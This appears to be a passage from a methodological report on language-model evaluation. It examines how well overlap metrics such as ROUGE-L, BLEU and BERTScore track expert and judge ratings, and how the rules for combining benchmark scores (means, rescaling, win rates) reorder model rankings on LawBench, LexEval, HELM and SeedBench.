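Business questions have even less fixed wording. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts wrote 413 questions about executive decisions in Europe, based on cases they had worked on. The questions cover finance, marketing, general business and product management. Six models answered them, and two experts rated each answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including reasoning and knowledge of local rules.

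For 32 of the questions, eight from each field, the team also had an expert-written answer, so it could compute overlap scores. Across individual answers, the experts' average rating correlated at 0.37 with ROUGE-Lsum, a version of ROUGE-L that matches long texts sentence by sentence, and at 0.27 with BLEU.

These correlations look weak until they are compared with the experts' agreement with each other. Two experts' ratings of the same answer correlated at only 0.29. If a third expert agreed with each of them to the same degree, the third expert's ratings would correlate with the average of the first two at

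$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+r)/2}} = \frac{0.29}{\sqrt{0.645}} = 0.36.$$

ROUGE-Lsum therefore predicted the experts' average about as well as another expert would have. The comparison is rough, because the 0.29 comes from the full set of questions and the 0.37 from only 32. The result also reflects noise in the ratings. The experts agreed more, at 0.52, when they checked answers against the question author's list of required points. Correlating ROUGE-Lsum with those checklist scores would be a stricter test.

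Eight finance questions are too few to draw a separate conclusion about finance. Particular caution is warranted with finance answers because, as found earlier, BERTScore barely changes when a figure is wrong.

### Averages over whole models

Arnal and colleagues conclude that the correlation across answers doesn't carry over to the ranking of models. Their averages for the 32 questions give a milder picture:

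| Model | ROUGE-Lsum | BLEU (0–100) | Experts' rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.43 | 3.7 | 4.15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.41 | 3.5 | 3.78 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.43 | 4.1 | 3.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.41 | 3.5 | 3.57 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.41 | 3.5 | 3.30 |
| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 2.4 | 3.10 |

ROUGE-Lsum puts ten of the 15 pairs of models in the same order as the experts, ties four at two decimal places, and reverses one, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Its main problem is that the models' scores barely differ. The top five are within 0.02 of each other, although the experts rated Fable 5 almost a full point above GLM-5.2. A DeepSeek judge that graded the full set of questions put all six models in the experts' order, though it exaggerated the gaps between them.

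Overlap scores can rank systems well when they all use the same model. Lee and colleagues compared ten ways of prompting a model or supplying it with statutes, and tried each with three models. Based on the published averages within each model, token F1 and the GPT-4o judge ordered 80 to 91% of the pairs of methods the same way. Both ranked the team's own retrieval method first with all three models. Answers from one model probably share much of their style, so a bias against that style affects all ten methods similarly.

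#### Fourteen models on astronomy problems

The astronomy study has more models than EuroExec but no human graders. Lama, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, used problems from the US astronomy olympiad. Fourteen models answered the 204 problems that don't need an image, and GPT-5 compared each answer with the official solution and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1. The correlations are between models' average scores, so each rests on 14 points. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation $r$ across $n$ models is

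$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh} r \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

| Metric | Correlation with judge scores | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.68 | 0.23 to 0.89 |
| BERTScore F1 | −0.11 | −0.61 to 0.45 |
| BLEU | −0.60 | −0.86 to −0.10 |

With so few points, the ROUGE-L figure is consistent with a relationship anywhere from weak to very strong, and the BERTScore figure is almost uninformative. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats the models as independent when four are Llama models, three are Gemma models and two are versions of GPT-OSS.

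The negative correlation for BLEU depends heavily on the three strongest models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS 120B. Recomputing it from the published averages gives −0.64, close to the reported figure. Without those three models, it shrinks to about −0.26, while the ROUGE-L correlation falls only from 0.67 to 0.56. The BLEU averages all lie between 0.011 and 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, so small differences in formatting can change how the models rank.

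BERTScore has a more basic problem in Lama and colleagues' study, where 13 of the 14 models had rescaled scores below 0. By this measure, those models' answers resembled the official solutions less than unrelated web sentences resemble each other. This is probably because the solutions are full of equations and symbols, while the web sentences are ordinary prose.

ROUGE-L tracked correctness best of the three, but it still misranked some models badly. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored higher on ROUGE-L than GPT-OSS 20B (0.172 to 0.148), although the judge scored them 0.03 and 0.33. Llama 3.1 70B also scored higher on ROUGE-L than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.206 to 0.191), although the judge scored them 0.26 and 0.68.

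The judge isn't a perfect standard either. When Sonnet re-marked the answers of five models, it gave the same mark as GPT-5 on 61 to 88% of them, depending on the model. GPT-OSS 20B's score rose from 0.33 to 0.49, which would make ROUGE-L's low score for this model even less accurate.

#### Four models on Greek exams

*Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, 2026) tested four models on two sets of Greek exam questions. Prot-Ex comes from the entrance exams for selective state schools and has 282 open-ended questions. Pan-Ex comes from the national university entrance exams and has 1,086. The team held back some questions from each set as a private test set. A judge model, Gemma-3-27B, graded answers from 0 to 1 using instructions for each subject.

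| Model | Prot-Ex, BERTScore (%) | Prot-Ex, judge (%) | Pan-Ex, BERTScore (%) | Pan-Ex, judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 71.29 | 84.21 | 63.86 | 75.49 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 69.36 | 83.46 | 66.88 | 74.01 |
| KriKri-8B | 68.31 | 69.93 | 64.77 | 59.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.11 | 45.48 | 65.68 | 30.81 |

All the BERTScores fall between 64 and 71%, while the judge's scores range from 31 to 84%. A narrow range can still put models in the right order, and on Prot-Ex, BERTScore and the judge rank all four models identically. On Pan-Ex, they order only two of the six model pairs the same way, and BERTScore ranks Qwen last while the judge ranks it first.

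No humans graded the answers for comparison, and Kyriazi and colleagues noticed that the judge sometimes gave a quarter of the marks for effort alone. Such leniency can't explain a gap of 45 points between Qwen and Llama. Qwen also beats Llama by 66% to 49% on Pan-Ex's closed questions, which can be scored without a judge.

#### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of models in law, does not use overlap scores in its ranking. It tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and 737 questions that need a written answer. Experts reviewed all the questions and reference answers.

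The main score for written answers is answer correctness. Three quarters of it is a language-model judge's assessment of how well the facts in the answer match those in the reference, and the rest is the similarity of the two texts' vectors. The team used two judges and averaged the results.

Manrique and colleagues also computed BLEU, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, but they report averages only for BERTScore. These range from 0.699 to 0.717, compared with 0.309 to 0.451 for answer correctness. They treat overlap scores only as supporting evidence because the scores measure resemblance rather than legal validity and can undervalue a valid answer that is worded differently. They also note that BLEU and ROUGE are low even for good legal prose, and that BERTScore barely distinguished the models.

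BERTScore averages fall in a narrow range, but across the 15 models the published averages still correlate with answer correctness at 0.73 (approximate 95% interval 0.34 to 0.90). Some of that correlation arises because a quarter of the correctness score is itself a vector similarity. BERTScore can also miss large differences between models. Qwen2.5 72B and Gemini 3.1 Pro both have a BERTScore of 0.712, but Gemini scores higher on answer correctness (0.447 against 0.340) and on the multiple-choice questions (91% right against 67%).

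This study has better evidence for its judges than the other two studies do. A second judge, which used a rubric, ranked the models in almost the same order as answer correctness did (Spearman's $\rho$ = 0.97). A legal expert and two students then scored 323 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or the models' names, and their ranking correlated with the second judge's at 0.88.

Answer correctness also ranked the models in much the same order as multiple-choice accuracy ($\rho$ = 0.94). In medicine, multiple-choice accuracy had almost no relation to overlap scores for open-ended answers. The Colombian result suggests that poor metrics caused part of that mismatch, but the evidence is inconclusive because the Colombian questions all test legal knowledge, whereas the medical tasks included summarising and writing notes.

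### Fixed wording and free wording

The studies differ in so much besides their field that their correlations aren't directly comparable:

| Field and study | Questions | Models | Verdict on correctness | Compared across | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean statutes, Lee and colleagues | 226 in the benchmark | 3 | In-house annotators | Answers | Token F1 0.61, BLEU 0.52, ROUGE-L 0.32 |
| Colombian law, Manrique and colleagues | 737 | 15 | Two judges with references | Models | BERTScore 0.73 (recomputed) |
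| Astronomy, Lama and colleagues | 204 | 14 | GPT-5 with references | Models | ROUGE-L 0.68, BERTScore −0.11, BLEU −0.60 |
| Greek exams, Kyriazi and colleagues | 282 and 1,086, some held back | 4 | Gemma-3-27B | Models | BERTScore orders 6 of 6 and 2 of 6 pairs correctly |
| European business, Arnal and colleagues | 32 | 6 | Two experts per answer | Answers | ROUGE-Lsum 0.37, BLEU 0.27 |

The figures across single answers only partly support the idea that overlap scores track correctness better when wording is fixed. Token F1 did best on statutes, and ROUGE did worst on legal summaries, which a lawyer can write in many ways. But ROUGE-Lsum did slightly better on business advice, which has the freest wording, than ROUGE-L did on Korean statutes. Differences in raters, languages and software may matter more than the field.

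Fixed wording also raises the scores of wrong answers. One question on Colombian law asks which article sets out the requirements for becoming a conciliator, and the right answer is "Article 28 of Law 2220 of 2022". A model that answers "Article 27 of Law 2220 of 2022" gets a ROUGE-L of 0.86. One that correctly answers "Article 28 of the General Conciliation Statute", another name for the same law, gets 0.43.

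These mistakes are common. The second judge in the Colombian study checked 5,140 numbered citations and found that 45.2% referred to a real provision that didn't support the claim, and another 1.6% to provisions that don't exist. Nagl describes a similar problem in CLERC, a benchmark of US case-law analysis, where the model with the highest ROUGE also had the highest rate of unsupported citations.

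The Greek exams allow a comparison between subjects with the same models, metric and judge. In mathematics, physics and chemistry on Pan-Ex, BERTScore agrees with the judge on 16 of 18 pairs of models. In Ancient Greek, Latin and history, it agrees on 7 of 18. In biology, a science with more prose and fewer formulas, it agrees on 2 of 6. Modern Greek is an exception, with agreement on all five pairs that the judge didn't tie. The models were also easier to rank in the mathematical subjects, because Llama was far behind the other three there.

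Astronomy also uses many formulas, but BERTScore showed no clear relation to correctness there. A formula determines the value of an answer, but a model can write that value in different ways. If the reference is "4200 km", the equivalent answer "4.2 × 10⁶ m" gets a ROUGE-L of 0 because it shares no token with the reference. The wrong answer "4300 km" gets 0.5 because its unit matches.

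## How do benchmarks combine accuracy with overlap scores?

The rule that a benchmark's authors choose for merging accuracy and overlap scores into a composite score can change the ranking of the models.

*Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025) needs no such rule, because it keeps the scores in separate columns. The study compared eleven models on two tasks from *LawBench* (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a Chinese legal benchmark. One is multiple-choice case analysis, scored by accuracy, and the other is answering people's legal queries, scored by ROUGE-L. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and four of the models did as follows:

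| Model | Case analysis, accuracy | Consultation, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The study's own fine-tuned model | 63.00 | 18.87 |
| GLM4-Chat-9B | 54.40 | 15.11 |
| GPT-4 | 48.60 | 19.65 |
| LaWGPT-7B-beta1.1 | 9.20 | 7.62 |

The fine-tuned model beats GLM4 on both tasks, so it ranks above GLM4 under every rule described below. GLM4 beats GPT-4 on one task and loses to it on the other. Readers who see the two columns can decide which task matters more, but a composite score has a fixed weight for each task.

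### Averaging over tasks

The simplest composite is a plain mean. If a model scores $m_t$ on task $t$ and there are $T$ tasks,

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t.$$

On the two tasks above, GLM4 would get 34.8 and GPT-4 34.1.

Fei and colleagues ranked 51 models by a plain mean over 20 tasks, which use seven metrics. Five tasks use accuracy, four use ROUGE-L, and most of the others use some version of F1. *LexEval* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2024) did the same for 38 models on 23 Chinese legal tasks, using accuracy for 19 and ROUGE-L for four. HELM Long Context, one of the public HELM leaderboards run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), tests models on very long inputs. It averages scores over five tasks, one of which uses ROUGE-L (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

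Under this rule, the weight of the overlap score depends only on how many tasks use it. ROUGE-L therefore makes up 20% of the overall score in LawBench, 17% in LexEval and 20% in HELM Long Context. The number of questions in a task makes no difference, so LexEval's translation task, with 250 questions, counts as much as its summarisation task, with 1,000.

Both legal teams had doubts about ROUGE-L. Fei and colleagues wrote that they used it for convenience and that it can't fully reflect human judgement, and Li and colleagues planned to add other metrics. The tasks' metrics seem unchanged, though. *PoliLegalLM* (2026), a report on a new legal model, lists ROUGE-L for LexEval's open-ended tasks, and a comparison table in *PLawBench* (2026) lists it for both benchmarks. PLawBench itself, a newer legal benchmark, uses rubrics.

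A plain mean also favours whatever ability has the most tasks. To prevent this, some researchers average within categories first and then across them. With $K$ categories and $T_k$ tasks in category $k$,

$$C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{t \in k} m_t\right).$$

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) uses this formula to compare training data in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. Its Arabic test has 16 tasks in four categories, and seven of the tasks test reading comprehension. Reading comprehension makes up 25% of the score, compared with 44% in a plain mean. Three of those seven tasks require the model to write an answer, and their combined weight is 11% instead of 19%.

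LongBench, a 2023 benchmark on long documents, also averages by category, mixing F1, ROUGE-L, accuracy and a code similarity measure. Its successor, LongBench v2, avoids the problem of mixed metrics by using only multiple-choice questions.

Averaging scores within groups of tasks first, rather than across all tasks at once, can reorder models that are close together. LexEval sorts its tasks into six levels, such as understanding and ethics, but its published average is taken without regard to level. In that average, Fuzi-Mingcha has 30.2, ChatLaw-33B 30.0 and ChatGLM2 29.9. Averaging within levels first gives them 26.9, 26.4 and 28.4, which moves ChatGLM2 from last of the three to first. ChatGLM2 rises because it did well on ethics, which gains weight, and badly on understanding, which loses weight.

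### Stated weights and effective weights

The weight in the formula says little about how much a score affects the ranking. If two models differ by $\Delta A$ in accuracy and $\Delta S$ in overlap score, and accuracy has weight $w$, their composite scores differ by

$$\Delta C = w\,\Delta A + (1-w)\,\Delta S.$$

A score on which all models are nearly equal adds almost the same amount to every composite, so it hardly affects the differences between them. Let $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_S$ be the spread of the models on each score, measured for example from the lowest model to the highest. The effective weight of accuracy is then

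$$e_A = \frac{w\,\sigma_A}{w\,\sigma_A + (1-w)\,\sigma_S}.$$

Suppose models' accuracy scores span 20 points and their BERTScores, which have a narrow range, span 3. In an equally weighted average, accuracy then has 20/23, or 87%, of the influence on differences between models. The two scores would have equal influence if accuracy were weighted at 13% and BERTScore at 87%.

The 87% may understate accuracy's influence on the composite. If 20 and 3 are standard deviations and the two scores are uncorrelated, accuracy accounts for $20^2/(20^2+3^2)$, or 98%, of the variance in the composite.

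HELM Long Context shows how little a stated weight of 20% can mean. These are the scores of its eleven models:

| Task | Metric | Lowest | Highest | Stated weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on one passage | String match | 0.56 | 0.88 | 20% | 28% |
| Questions needing several passages | String match | 0.35 | 0.70 | 20% | 31% |
| Multiple choice on a novel | Exact match | 0.72 | 0.97 | 20% | 22% |
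| Summary of a novel | ROUGE-L | 0.110 | 0.176 | 20% | 6% |
| Finding one of several similar texts | Text similarity | 0.099 | 0.256 | 20% | 14% |

The leaderboard's summarisation task, scored with ROUGE-L, had no effect on how the models ranked. Averaging only the other four tasks leaves all eleven models in the same order, and Llama 4 Scout ranks eighth despite having the highest ROUGE-L score.

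LawBench has a similar problem. Fei and colleagues put their metric for predicting prison terms on a scale from 0 to 1 so that it would fit better with the others, but sharing a scale doesn't give metrics the same spread. In their table of six leading models, five score between 76 and 83 on this task when the prompt omits the text of the law, while case-analysis accuracy ranges from 7 to 49.

An overlap score can also have too much influence, especially ROUGE-L, which depends heavily on length. Suppose several models are within 5 points of each other on accuracy, but their average ROUGE-L scores span 25 points because some write much longer answers than others. In an equally weighted average, ROUGE-L then has 25/30, or 83%, of the influence, most of it due to length.

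A metric's effective weight depends on which models are compared. Adding a few very weak models widens the spread of accuracy scores and so increases accuracy's effective weight, even though the formula stays the same.

### When a composite reverses an accuracy lead

Suppose model A leads model B by $a$ points in accuracy but trails by $d$ points on the overlap score. A's composite score is lower when $wa - (1-w)d < 0$, which means

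$$d > \frac{w}{1-w}\,a.$$

If a benchmark weights accuracy and overlap equally, the more accurate of two models ranks lower when its overlap deficit is larger than its accuracy lead. If accuracy gets 75% of the weight, the deficit has to be more than three times the lead, and at 90%, more than nine times.

In the first table, GLM4 scores 5.8 points higher than GPT-4 in accuracy and 4.54 points lower in ROUGE-L. An equally weighted average of the two therefore ranks GLM4 higher, but GPT-4 would rank higher if the weight on accuracy were below 44%.

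In LexEval, including ROUGE-L reverses the accuracy order of two models. ChatLaw-33B averages 33.0 on the 19 accuracy tasks and Fuzi-Mingcha averages 30.0, but on the four ROUGE-L tasks ChatLaw-33B averages 15.6 and Fuzi-Mingcha 31.1. Accuracy has a weight of $w = 19/23$, so $w/(1-w)$ is 4.75. Fuzi-Mingcha therefore ranks higher overall if its ROUGE-L lead is more than 4.75 times ChatLaw-33B's accuracy lead of 2.98 points, which is 14.2 points. Its ROUGE-L lead is 15.5 points, so it ranks ninth and ChatLaw-33B tenth.

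A single task causes this reversal. Fuzi-Mingcha has a ROUGE-L of 57.8 on summarisation, while the next best of the 15 models in the published table has 33.9. If Fuzi-Mingcha had also scored 33.9, its average would be 29.2 and it would drop to twelfth. Its high score may come from training on similar summaries rather than from legal skill. Fei and colleagues suspected that the model had seen test data for another task, reading comprehension, on which it scored 97.6 while every other model scored below 65.

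An accuracy lead of 3 points can be noise if the benchmark is small, so a composite that reverses the accuracy ranking isn't always wrong. But the overlap score caused the reversal, so readers need some evidence that overlap measures quality on those tasks.

### Rescaling the scores first

One way to make metrics more comparable is baseline rescaling, as for BERTScore. With the chance level $b$ as the baseline and a maximum score of 1,

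$$m' = \frac{m-b}{1-b}.$$

A model that gets 40% on four-option questions is 15 points above chance out of a possible 75, so its rescaled score is 0.20. Alrashed and Orabona rescaled each task's score this way before averaging.

Rescaling changes the spread of scores as well as their level, because it divides every difference by $1-b$. It multiplies differences by 1.33 on four-option questions and by 2 on two-option questions, so two-option tasks gain influence relative to four-option ones.

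For questions with a written answer, Alrashed and Orabona set the chance level at zero. This is reasonable for exact match and token F1 but would be badly wrong for BERTScore, whose chance level in the Reddit study was 0.84. In the earlier example, the models' scores spanned 20 points on accuracy and 3 on BERTScore. Rescaling with chance levels of 0.25 for accuracy and 0.84 for BERTScore widens these spreads to 26.7 and 18.8 points, and accuracy's effective weight in an equal average falls from 87% to 59%.

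Min–max rescaling sets the lowest model on each task to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$m' = \frac{m - m_{\min}}{m_{\max} - m_{\min}}.$$

Every task then has the same distance between its lowest and highest scores, so the stated and effective weights agree if spread is measured that way. This reverses the order of GLM4 and GPT-4. When the scale is based on all eleven models from the legal study, GPT-4 averages 0.87 and GLM4 averages 0.73.

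The drawback is that each model's score now depends on the other models. LaWGPT-7B-beta1.1 has the lowest score on both tasks. If the study had left it out, GLM4 would have had the lowest ROUGE-L, and GLM4's average would have dropped from 0.73 to 0.40 without any change in its answers. Fixed end points, such as the random floor and a human expert's score, would avoid this.

Min–max rescaling also magnifies noise. If all models are equally good at a task, their scores will still differ slightly by chance, and the formula stretches those differences over the full range from 0 to 1.

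### Mean rank and win rate

A benchmark can also ignore the size of the differences and use only the order. Let $r_{it}$ be the rank of model $i$ on task $t$, with 1 for the best. Its mean rank is

$$\bar r_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{it}.$$

The mean win rate is the share of the other models that a model beats, averaged over tasks. If there are $M$ models and no ties, it equals

$$W_i = \frac{M - \bar r_i}{M-1},$$

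so both measures produce the same order. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) likens HELM's win rate to a Borda count, a voting system in which candidates get points for their position on each ballot. Here the tasks act as the voters.

In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) used the mean win rate to combine accuracy on multiple-choice questions with metrics such as F1 for short answers and BLEU for translations. They considered a plain mean, which is easy to understand and can be interpreted on its own, but called averaging different metrics "dubious semantically". A win rate has a clear meaning whatever the metrics' units, but they acknowledge that it depends on which other models are in the comparison.

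That dependence can reverse two models. Suppose a benchmark has three multiple-choice tasks and two open-ended ones, with all scores from 0 to 100:

| Model | Accuracy 1 | Accuracy 2 | Accuracy 3 | ROUGE-L 1 | ROUGE-L 2 | Mean rank, A and B only | Mean rank with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 70 | 20 | 22 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| B | 60 | 58 | 55 | 24 | 26 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 40 | 35 | 30 | 22 | 24 | – | 2.6 |

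With only A and B, A has the better mean rank because it wins three of the five tasks. C is far worse than both on accuracy, but its ROUGE-L scores fall between theirs. Adding C moves A from second to third on both open-ended tasks and leaves B's ranks unchanged, so B takes the lead even though neither model's answers have changed. A plain mean gives A 53.4 and B 44.6 with or without C.

Ranks also count small differences as much as large ones. B is 4 points ahead on each ROUGE-L task and at least 15 points behind on each accuracy task. In the legal study, GLM4 ranks second on accuracy but tenth on ROUGE-L, where it is only 4.5 points behind the best model. Its mean rank is 6, compared with 2 for GPT-4.

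The scores from HELM Long Context show how much the rule matters for real models. The table shows the top five models, with each model's place in brackets. The leaderboard publishes the plain mean, and the other two columns are recomputed from its scores for all eleven models, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Model | Plain mean | Mean after min–max rescaling | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
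| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 (1) | 0.940 (1) | 0.92 (1) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 (2) | 0.699 (2) | 0.65 (5) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 (3) | 0.689 (5) | 0.70 (3) |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 (4) | 0.692 (3) | 0.67 (4) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 (5) | 0.690 (4) | 0.72 (2) |

GPT-4.1 comes first under all three rules. GPT-4.1 mini is second and Llama 4 Maverick fifth by plain mean, but they swap places by win rate, because Maverick is usually a little better than its rivals, while GPT-4.1 mini is well ahead of most of them on one task and near the bottom on another. With 100 questions per task, each plain mean has a standard error of roughly 0.015. The two models' means are only 0.011 apart, so the data can't reliably separate them.

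HELM's newer leaderboards have moved away from the win rate. HELM Long Context and Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) both report a mean score, and HELM Arabic uses a model to grade the answers to its open-ended task. Further changes are unlikely because HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to the project's software page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

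### A weighted sum within each answer

The rules so far combine scores from different tasks. When every answer has two scores, a benchmark can also combine them answer by answer. RAGAS, an open-source package for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents, does this in a measure called answer correctness. A language model first breaks the answer and the reference into single statements and sorts them into three groups: those in both texts (TP), those only in the answer (FP) and those only in the reference (FN). The factual score is

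$$F = \frac{TP}{TP + \tfrac{1}{2}(FP + FN)},$$

and the package adds the similarity $S$ between the vectors of the two texts. With the default weights,

$$\text{answer correctness} = 0.75\,F + 0.25\,S.$$

The Colombian law benchmark gave its factual score $F$ a weight of 0.75 and its similarity score a weight of 0.25. Suppose the reference makes two statements, and an answer repeats one but gets the other wrong. Then TP, FP and FN are all 1, and $F$ is 0.5. If the vectors have a similarity of 0.9, the answer scores 0.60. An answer with no correct statements and a similarity of 0.8 still scores 0.20.

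Vector similarity usually varies less than factual agreement, so its effective weight is below 25%. If $F$ ranges from 0 to 1 across answers and $S$ from 0.7 to 0.9, factual agreement accounts for 0.75 of the 0.80-point range in the combined score, or 94%. Similarity then mostly adds a nearly constant amount to every score.

Averaging these sums over all answers gives the same result as averaging each part separately and then combining the averages. The reversal condition therefore also applies here, with $F$ in place of accuracy. It no longer applies exactly if the benchmark marks each answer right or wrong by whether its sum reaches a pass mark, because a little extra similarity can then make a partly wrong answer pass.

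### One number or several?

A single combined score lets people compare dozens of models at a glance, which they can't do with 23 columns. It also covers several abilities, so a model can't come first by doing well on only one task. The resulting rankings can also agree well with other evidence. Stanford CRFM found a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between the rankings on HELM Long Context and those on its general capabilities leaderboard, even though the long-context score mixes four metrics.

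The main objection to a plain mean over tasks is that one point of accuracy offsets one point of ROUGE-L, although the units differ. On LexEval's privacy task, one point of accuracy means five more right answers out of 500. On a 100-word summary with a reference of the same length, one point of ROUGE-L means one more shared word in the right order, which few lawyers would value as much as five more right answers.

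Rescaling and ranking make scores in different units comparable, but they don't determine how much weight summarization should get relative to multiple-choice questions. That depends on what the reader wants the model for. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced HELM, argues that no single way of combining scores can satisfy all preferences and suit all circumstances. If one model is better on every task, almost any rule will show it. Otherwise the choice of rule depends on a preference, and whoever chooses it should state that preference.

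Publishing the separate scores beside the composite takes almost no effort and lets readers apply their own weights. Authors can also check whether a conclusion holds under a different rule for combining scores. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) combined results both by score and by rank. Under both rules, the new Italian model they tested came out ahead of four other Italian models and behind GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-8B.

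## Can the combined score change which model comes first?

The combined score can change which model comes first, and a plant-breeding benchmark gives enough detail to show how. *SeedBench* (Ying, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 language models on 2,264 questions of 11 types. It scores the five types with a fixed set of options, the closed tasks, by accuracy or F1, and the six that require written answers by ROUGE-L. The overall score is a plain mean of the 11 task scores, so the closed tasks have 45% of the weight and the ROUGE-L tasks 55%. Scores run from 0 to 100, and those below come from prompts without example answers unless noted otherwise.

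### GPT-4o mini against Claude 3.5 Sonnet

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, beats Anthropic's more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet by more than four points overall. The results by task look quite different:

| Task | Metric | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Accuracy | 57.50 | 57.50 | 0 |
| Several right options | F1 | 74.68 | 72.33 | 2.35 |
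| Fill in the blank | ROUGE-L | 25.84 | 17.88 | 7.96 |
| Open generation | ROUGE-L | 21.82 | 44.47 | −22.65 |
| Summary | ROUGE-L | 33.97 | 49.51 | −15.54 |
| Key information | ROUGE-L | 44.94 | 60.66 | −15.72 |
| Multiple choice, with a passage | Accuracy | 98.23 | 97.35 | 0.88 |
| Several right options, with a passage | F1 | 97.67 | 95.38 | 2.29 |
| Fill in the blank, with a passage | ROUGE-L | 85.97 | 85.30 | 0.67 |
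| Open generation, with a passage | ROUGE-L | 44.58 | 57.73 | −13.15 |
| Classifying a passage | Accuracy | 88.17 | 84.23 | 3.94 |
| **Mean of the five closed tasks** | | 83.25 | 81.36 | 1.89 |
| **Mean of the six ROUGE-L tasks** | | 42.85 | 52.59 | −9.74 |
| **Overall** | | 61.22 | 65.67 | −4.45 |

Claude ties or leads on all seven tasks with short answers, including the two fill-in-the-blank tasks that use ROUGE-L. It loses only the four tasks with long answers, but it loses those by 13 to 23 points each. By the reversal condition, Claude would rank higher overall only if the closed tasks had a weight above

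$$\frac{9.74}{1.89 + 9.74} = 0.84,$$

or 84%, nearly twice their weight in the benchmark.

Claude's lead on the closed tasks is small enough to be chance. Scores for multiple choice with a passage move in steps of about 0.88 points, which fits a set of 113 questions, so Claude leads there by a single question. The sampling error of the five-task mean is probably a point or more. When the prompt included one example answer, Claude still led on the closed tasks (82.19 to 80.26) and GPT-4o mini still led overall (64.51 to 60.84), but the questions were the same, so this is not independent evidence. It is safest to treat the two models as about equal on the closed tasks, so the long answers alone put GPT-4o mini ahead.

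In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) argued that averaging metrics on different scales, as this combined score does, can lead to spurious conclusions. They proposed combining each task's ranking of the systems instead. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers eight such procedures based on voting theory, and adds that the system with the highest average may beat the others only on a few outlying tasks.

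The order of the two models depends on whether they are ranked against each other or among all 26. Claude scores higher than GPT-4o mini on six tasks, lower on four and the same on one. But among all 26 models, Claude's mean rank is worse (10.0, against 8.2 for GPT-4o mini), because many other models also score higher than Claude on the long answers.

### First place

DeepSeek-V3 leads the benchmark with 68.37, and GPT-4 is second with 67.88. DeepSeek-V3 scores higher on the closed tasks (87.26 to 83.51), and GPT-4 on the ROUGE-L tasks (54.87 to 52.62). GPT-4 would come first if the closed tasks made up less than 37% of the combined score.

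The next table recomputes the ranking for five weights:

| Weight of closed tasks | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Claude's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2-57B | GLM-4-Plus | 12 |
| 25% | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2-57B | GLM-4-Plus | 11 |
| 45% (published) | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | GLM-4-Plus | Qwen2-57B | 10 |
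| 75% | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4 | GLM-4-Plus | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2-72B | 9 |
| 100% | DeepSeek-V3 | GLM-4-Plus | Qwen2-72B | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 |

GPT-4o mini ranks tenth on the closed tasks alone but third in the published ranking. ROUGE-L has a large influence on the ranking because the leading models differ more on it than on the closed tasks. Among the ten models with the best overall scores, the closed-task means span 6.2 points and the ROUGE-L means span 12.0, which gives the closed tasks an effective weight of only 30%.

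With one example in the prompt, first place is even less secure. DeepSeek-V3 scores 69.81 and GPT-4 69.63, but GPT-4 moves ahead if the weight of the closed tasks falls below 43%. A seventh ROUGE-L task would have lowered that weight from 45% to 42%, and GPT-4 would have come first if its lead on that task had matched its average lead on the other six.

### Why a very small model outscores Claude on open questions

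Qwen2-0.5B has half a billion parameters and is small enough to run on a phone. It scores higher than Claude on open generation (31.21 to 21.82) but lower on multiple choice (40.5 to 57.5). It ranks 22nd of 26 on multiple choice but 11th on open generation, where it also beats Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the same developer with 144 times as many parameters.

Answer length is a more likely explanation for the small model's lead than knowledge, because knowing more about plant breeding should help a model on both tasks. Under the length ceiling, answers about eight times as long as their references would get a ROUGE-L of roughly 22 out of 100 even if they contained every reference word for word. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below the pass mark of 0.3, whether or not they were right.

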